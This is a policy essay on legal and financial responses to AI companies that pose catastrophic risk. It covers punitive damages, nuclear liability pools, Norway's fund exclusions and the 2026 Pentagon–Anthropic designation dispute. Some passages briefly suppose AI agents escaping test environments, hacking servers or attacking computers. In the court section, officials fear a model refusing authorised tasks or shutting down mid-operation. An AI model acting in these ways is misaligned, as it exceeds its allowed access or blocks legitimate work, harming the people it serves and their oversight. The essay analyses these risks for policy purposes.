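Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggested a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that the company can afford to pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same conduct might have caused. The company would therefore pay for the uninsurable risk before a disaster that could leave no one to sue or no money to collect.

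A simple version of the formula is:

punitive damages = (q × U) ÷ p

Here q is the chance, at the time the company decided to use the system, that the uninsurable disaster would happen. U is the loss the company could never pay, and p is the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. The formula divides by p because most risky decisions never reach a court.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases an AI agent with a 10% chance of causing a $200 million cyberattack. The agent also has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster, of which $9 trillion would go unpaid. The unpaid part of the risk is worth $90 million:

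$9 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $90 million

If the cyberattack happens, the company pays $200 million in compensation and $900 million in punitive damages. The attack has a one-in-ten chance of happening, so before releasing the agent, the company would expect to pay $110 million. Of this, $20 million is the expected harm from the cyberattack and $90 million is for the larger danger, for which it would otherwise pay nothing. The company then has a financial reason to spend up to $90 million on removing that danger.

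The award changes enormously with the estimate of the risk. The table keeps the 10% chance of a $200 million cyberattack.

| Possible disaster | Chance | Unpaid loss | Punitive damages | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | 1 in 100,000 | $9 trillion | $900 million | 4.5 |
| A million deaths | 1 in 1,000 | $9 trillion | $90 billion | 450 |
| Human extinction | 1 in 1 million | $80 quadrillion | $800 billion | 4,000 |

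Serious estimates of AI risk differ by far more than the hundredfold gap between the first two rows, so two honest juries could hear the same evidence and one award $900 million and the other $90 billion. The larger award might bankrupt a company that had done little wrong. But ignoring the risk means assuming it is zero, which is probably a worse guess than a jury's estimate.

American law would have to change, too. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, whereas Weil would allow them even without malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. That guideline would permit the award in the first row but probably not the others. Weil's supporters can point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the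 defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first. If a system works perfectly until it causes a catastrophe, no court can make the company pay for the risk beforehand. A company might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. To address this, Weil proposes larger awards when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. An agent that escapes its test environment and hacks a server would lead to a larger award than a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

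Large awards would give companies a stronger financial reason to hide accidents. OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of its known losses of control even though it did not face damages on this scale. Companies would hide fewer accidents if failing to report one cost more than admitting it and hidden accidents had a good chance of being discovered.

Some economists would object that a company facing the full cost of its risks should also receive the full benefit of its products. If an AI system helps to cure a disease, patients gain far more than they pay the developer. Charging the developer for every possible harm could stop some projects that would do more good than harm. The same objection applies to many useful products, yet courts still make a drug company pay when its carelessness hurts someone. The objection is stronger when a company is charged for a disaster that never happened.

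### How the Price-Anderson Act treats nuclear accidents

The United States took almost the opposite approach with nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies were reluctant to build reactors that could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

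The industry has since replaced the government's share with a pool. The operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large US reactors pay up to about $166 million for each one they own, whoever caused it. With 95 reactors, the total is:

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion

Liability is capped at that amount. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims, but it hasn't promised to pay them in full. In exchange for the cap, operators give up many of their legal defences after a severe accident, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The US Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because victims might have recovered even less from a bankrupt operator without it.

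The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost the insurers only about $71 million. But in 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and waste storage after the Fukushima disaster would cost ¥13.5 trillion, or about $120 billion. The American pool would cover less than a seventh of that.

The Act guarantees victims a large sum quickly, but it leaves the public with the worst losses. Weil's proposal would make the company pay for the worst losses in advance, through court cases that might never arise. A pool would be easier to run, because a judge wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a disaster, but it would cover much less of the danger. If five AI companies each pledged $20 billion, together they could pay for only 1% of a $10 trillion disaster.

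A cap is also harder to justify for AI. Congress capped nuclear liability to attract investors to an industry that barely existed. Anthropic raised $81 billion without such protection, even after warning investors about uninsurable losses.

The pool may be more useful than the cap, because it gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades its members' plants. Similarly, if Google had to pay for an accident at SpaceX, it would want SpaceX to be careful. But AI would be harder to inspect than American reactors, which stay at known sites. An AI pool would miss foreign developers, and anyone could copy an open-weight model long after its developer had stopped paying in.

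## What should follow if a company meets the criteria?

Private parties, as well as courts and legislatures, can treat a dangerous company differently. Investors can sell its shares, insurers can refuse to cover it, and engineers can turn down its job offers. The table lists the treatments roughly from mildest to most severe, with proposed criteria for justifying each one.

| Treatment | Criteria that would justify it | How strong the evidence should be |
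|---|---|---|
| Closer scrutiny | Capacity | A plausible path to catastrophe, with no need to show fault |
| Duty to prove safety before proceeding | Capacity and causal contribution | Serious doubt about whether existing precautions work |
| Licensing | Capacity, control and lack of accountability | Good evidence that careless developers would be dangerous, and tests that can identify them |
| Exclusion by investors or insurers | Causal contribution and conduct for investors; private gain with public loss for insurers | A documented case against the company for investors; a loss too uncertain to price for insurers |
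| Refusal to work for the company | Causal contribution and conduct | A reasonable personal belief |
| Public ownership | Private gain with public loss, and lack of accountability | Strong evidence that milder rules have failed and that the state would be more careful |
| Prohibition | Capacity, causal contribution and lack of control | Strong evidence that no available precaution is enough |

Severe treatments need stronger evidence because they do more damage when applied by mistake. As in Learned Hand's test for negligence, a treatment is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the company is dangerous. Inspections that cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm if the company is dangerous are worthwhile if that probability is above 1%. A ban that costs $30 billion in lost products and would prevent $50 billion of harm is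 worthwhile only if the probability is above 60%.

A ban on one company also prevents less harm if rivals take its place. If rivals would cause 80% of the $50 billion in harm expected from a dangerous company, banning it would prevent only $10 billion, and the ban would cost more than it saved even if the company were certainly dangerous. Severe treatments therefore usually make more sense for an activity, such as training models above a certain capability, than for a single company.

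A duty to prove safety puts the burden of proof on the company. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that new medicines are safe, a rule passed after a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. An AI company could not prove that its next model had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, so a law that required this would amount to a ban. A more practical law would list specific dangers and require outside evaluators to confirm that the safeguards against them work.

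Licensing adds the power to stop a developer that breaks the rules. Sam Altman suggested it to the US Senate in May 2023. Critics replied that it would protect companies like OpenAI from smaller competitors, and a high fixed cost of compliance could do that. Requiring licences only for the most capable models would reduce the problem.

Public ownership would remove shareholders' incentive to take risks, but governments also race each other. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant, and state-owned companies are the largest sources of carbon emissions. Government control of the best AI would also increase the danger of concentrated power. Nationalisation is a real enough possibility that Nolan lists it among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

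### How Norway excludes companies

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, or Oil Fund, invests the country's income from oil and gas. It is worth about $2 trillion and owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Until a pause in November 2025, it had one of the best-developed systems for excluding companies on ethical grounds.

The fund's product criteria ruled out companies that make tobacco, nuclear weapons or key parts for nuclear weapons, however well those companies behaved. Boeing and Airbus were both on the list, although they are better known for passenger aircraft.

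The conduct criteria covered serious human rights abuses, severe environmental damage, gross corruption and other grave violations of ethical norms. They required only an "unacceptable risk" that the company was contributing to such harm or responsible for it, so the fund could act before a disaster happened.

A conduct case went through several steps:

1. The Council on Ethics, an independent group of advisers, investigated the company and asked it for information.
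2. The company could comment on a draft of the Council's findings.
3. The Council recommended exclusion, observation or no action.
4. Norges Bank, the central bank, decided. It could try to change the company as a shareholder instead.
5. The bank published its decision and the Council published its reasons.
6. The Council could recommend readmission if the company changed.

The mining company Rio Tinto shows how a company could get off the list. The fund excluded it in 2008 over environmental damage from the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, and readmitted it in 2019 after it sold its interest in the mine. But the buyer was an Indonesian state company and the mine kept operating, so the sale ended Rio Tinto's contribution to the damage without stopping the damage itself.

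Norway's sovereign wealth fund at first excluded companies that got at least 30% of their revenue from coal used for power, which missed large companies with many other businesses. In 2019 Norway added an absolute limit of 20 million tonnes of coal a year, and the fund excluded the mining company Glencore the following year. A similar revenue test for AI might catch OpenAI and miss Google, even if their models were equally dangerous.

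No major fund is known to have excluded a company for adding to catastrophic AI risk. The conduct criteria of Norway's sovereign wealth fund could probably cover such a case, but its Council on Ethics would need evidence about the particular company. Excluding all companies that develop frontier AI would be simpler, but it would treat the most careful developer the same as the least careful.

Excluding these companies would also be expensive, because the companies that build or supply frontier AI make up a large part of the stock market. Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister, warned in 2025 that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest technology companies because of their work for Israel, rather than AI safety. Parliament then paused the Council's work. *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norge, which campaigns against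 nuclear weapons, says that temporary rules now prevent the fund from excluding any company on ethical grounds.

In October 2026 a government-appointed committee recommended letting Norway's Oil Fund invest in Western companies that make nuclear weapons (Wergeland and Lydersen, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, 2026). Critics were furious (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). The committee also proposed giving Norges Bank more responsibility for following up companies (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). It seems that even a careful system of exclusion may not survive if it threatens large profits or if a country's view of its security changes.

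### Does exclusion work?

The campaign Don't Bank on the Bomb publishes the names of banks, pension funds and insurers that finance nuclear weapons makers, which Luke Kemp counts among his "agents of doom". In early 2025 the campaign counted 260 financial institutions with substantial investments in the industry, down from 287 a year earlier. But the value of the shares and bonds they held had risen from about $477 billion to $514 billion. The campaign may have persuaded some investors to leave, but it has not deprived the industry of financing.

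Economists would expect divestment to have little financial effect on a company. When a fund sells shares, another investor buys them, and the company loses nothing. Its cost of capital rises only if so many investors stay away that the rest demand a higher return. The finance scholars Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise a company's cost of capital by over one percentage point. An earlier study of the boycott of apartheid South Africa also found little effect on share prices.

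Exclusion has more effect when a company is raising money. If a boycott had lowered the price of Anthropic's shares by 2% when it went public, the company would have received about $1.6 billion less. Banks can also be harder to replace than shareholders. Daniel Green and Boris Vallée found that coal companies borrowed less and were more likely to close plants when their banks stopped lending to coal. Frontier AI companies currently have far more willing investors than coal companies.

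Insurers could have more influence, but only if the law required AI companies to have catastrophe cover. In late 2025, several insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An AI company without catastrophe cover can usually keep operating. If governments made this cover compulsory, as they do for drivers' insurance, insurers' refusal to provide it could work as a ban.

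### Refusing to work for an AI company

Workers have sometimes changed what a technology company does. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other contractors continued the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

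A resignation can also inform the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Former employees could then speak more freely about safety.

The main argument against refusing to work for such a company is that the most worried people would leave first. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous release. If 20 of the 30 resign, and only one in ten of their replacements would object, the number of objectors falls to 12. Resigning may still be right if the company ignores objections or can't easily replace the people who leave.

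A worker can turn down a job at an AI company on weaker evidence than a government would need to act against it, because the worker bears most of the consequences and the company can still hire somebody else. The case is different if many employers or professional bodies agree to shun people who have worked at AI companies, since those people could lose their careers without a chance to defend themselves.

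### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation concerned national security and included no finding about catastrophic AI risk, but it is still a useful test of what happens when a government officially labels an AI company.

The Pentagon used two laws. One defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a sensitive military computer system, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Congress passed that law in 2010, when it was worried about attacks through an increasingly global technology industry.

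The dispute was over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

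On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model. Using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. When the deadline arrived, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

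The Pentagon gave the reasons in a four-page memo written three days later. It warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. But Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it could not access or change a model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic about the contract: "I think we are very close here".

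The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis, since an army needs to know that its equipment will work. The official also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the military call them in real time to request an exception to the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the designation, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for Hegseth's order that contractors end even their civilian business with Anthropic, which the government later conceded had no basis in the statute.

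### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not shown that Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law, passed in 2018. It cited an active military conflict and the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

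Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim and raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

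On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own words suggest Congress had different threats in mind.

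The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but any future label would require a choice between the standards they used. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the appeals court asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. If a reasonable fear were enough to label a company a catastrophic risk actor, a government could probably label any frontier developer it chose, since nobody fully understands how their models work.

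The Pentagon also objected to limits that Anthropic had imposed partly for safety, whereas a regulator concerned with catastrophe would be more likely to ask whether a company's limits were strict enough. A company could therefore receive two official labels for opposite reasons.

### Would a label punish candour?

When a company writes frankly about the dangers of its work, its critics can use what it wrote as evidence that it knew about them. The nonprofits suing the AI companies have already used warnings from the companies' leaders in this way. If labeling a company a catastrophic risk actor depended on such statements, lawyers would advise companies to make fewer of them.

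The Pentagon dispute shows this worry is realistic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the government's actions, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. In a brief to the court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that those actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's risks, including "catastrophic misuse".

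Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, which encourages them to admit mistakes. An AI regulator could similarly require the same tests and reports from every frontier company, count prompt reports in a company's favour, and punish concealment. It should still act when a report reveals serious danger, because otherwise a company could avoid any consequences by confessing.

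### Would development move elsewhere?

If labeling a company a catastrophic risk actor made its work more expensive in one country, it might move, or less careful rivals might gain customers. But threats to leave are poor evidence of what a company will do. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said days later that it had no plans to leave.

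A government can regulate access to its market, as the EU does, so that a developer gains little by moving its offices. This doesn't stop a foreign company that is willing to give up those customers, or a foreign army. The more severe the treatment, the more it needs an international agreement. Scrutiny can reasonably start in one country because it imposes little burden, but a ban in one country could let a developer with weaker safeguards take the lead.

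### What if the label delays benefits?

Delay can cost lives. Suppose AI would produce a medicine that saves a million people a year, and a safety rule delays it by six months. The delay costs 500,000 lives. If the rule also lowers the chance of an extinction that would kill eight billion people, the lives saved and lost are equal when:

500,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 16,000

The delay therefore prevents more deaths than it causes if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can yet measure whether a six-month delay would achieve it. A regulator can avoid much of the difficulty by restricting only the training of more capable models and leaving existing ones available to medical researchers.

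### Keeping politics out of the decision

Governments could also use a catastrophic risk label against companies they dislike. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals court's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the next company punished might be one that criticised the president over another issue.

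The table compares Norway's conduct process before the pause with the Pentagon's designation.

| Safeguard | Norway's fund | The Pentagon's designation |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, in public guidelines | Yes, in two statutes, though judges disagree about whether Anthropic met them |
| Equal application | The same rules for every company in the portfolio | The Pentagon singled out Anthropic, although it conceded that other models were just as opaque |
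| Notice and a chance to reply | The company could comment on a draft | None before the announcement |
| Review or appeal | The Council could reopen a case | 30 days to ask the Pentagon to reconsider, then the courts |
| A way off the list | Readmission if the company changed | No expiry date; the designation was permanent unless the Pentagon or a court reversed it |

A government that restricts a company's business should give it at least as much protection as Norway's fund does, because the fund is only choosing its own investments when it sells shares. Lin held that, unless there is real urgency, the government must tell a company about a planned national security designation, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The appeals court found no constitutional violation in the designation it reviewed, so how much notice the Constitution requires is still in dispute.

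A legislature can still guarantee companies notice before they are labeled catastrophic risk actors. The law could allow an immediate order in an emergency, such as when an AI system is still attacking other computers, but require a hearing within days. It could also give the decision to an independent agency, so that a minister in a contract dispute with a company could not label it.

Appeals need to be fast. The 2018 law gives a company 60 days to ask a court to review its exclusion (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition within days and then waited more than six months for a decision. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could survive that wait, but a start-up might not.

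A regulator should use the same tests for every company, including companies that have good relations with the government and foreign companies that want to sell in its market. If one developer's safeguards fail and another's succeed, the regulator can treat them differently, provided that it publishes its reasons.

A label should expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless the regulator renews it with new evidence. A company should be able to leave the list earlier if it shows that it has fixed the problem or stopped the dangerous activity. As the Grasberg mine shows, the regulator should also check whether another company has taken over the activity. If a company stopped training frontier models but sold its best model and its chips to a less careful rival, it might deserve to leave the list, but the public would be no safer.
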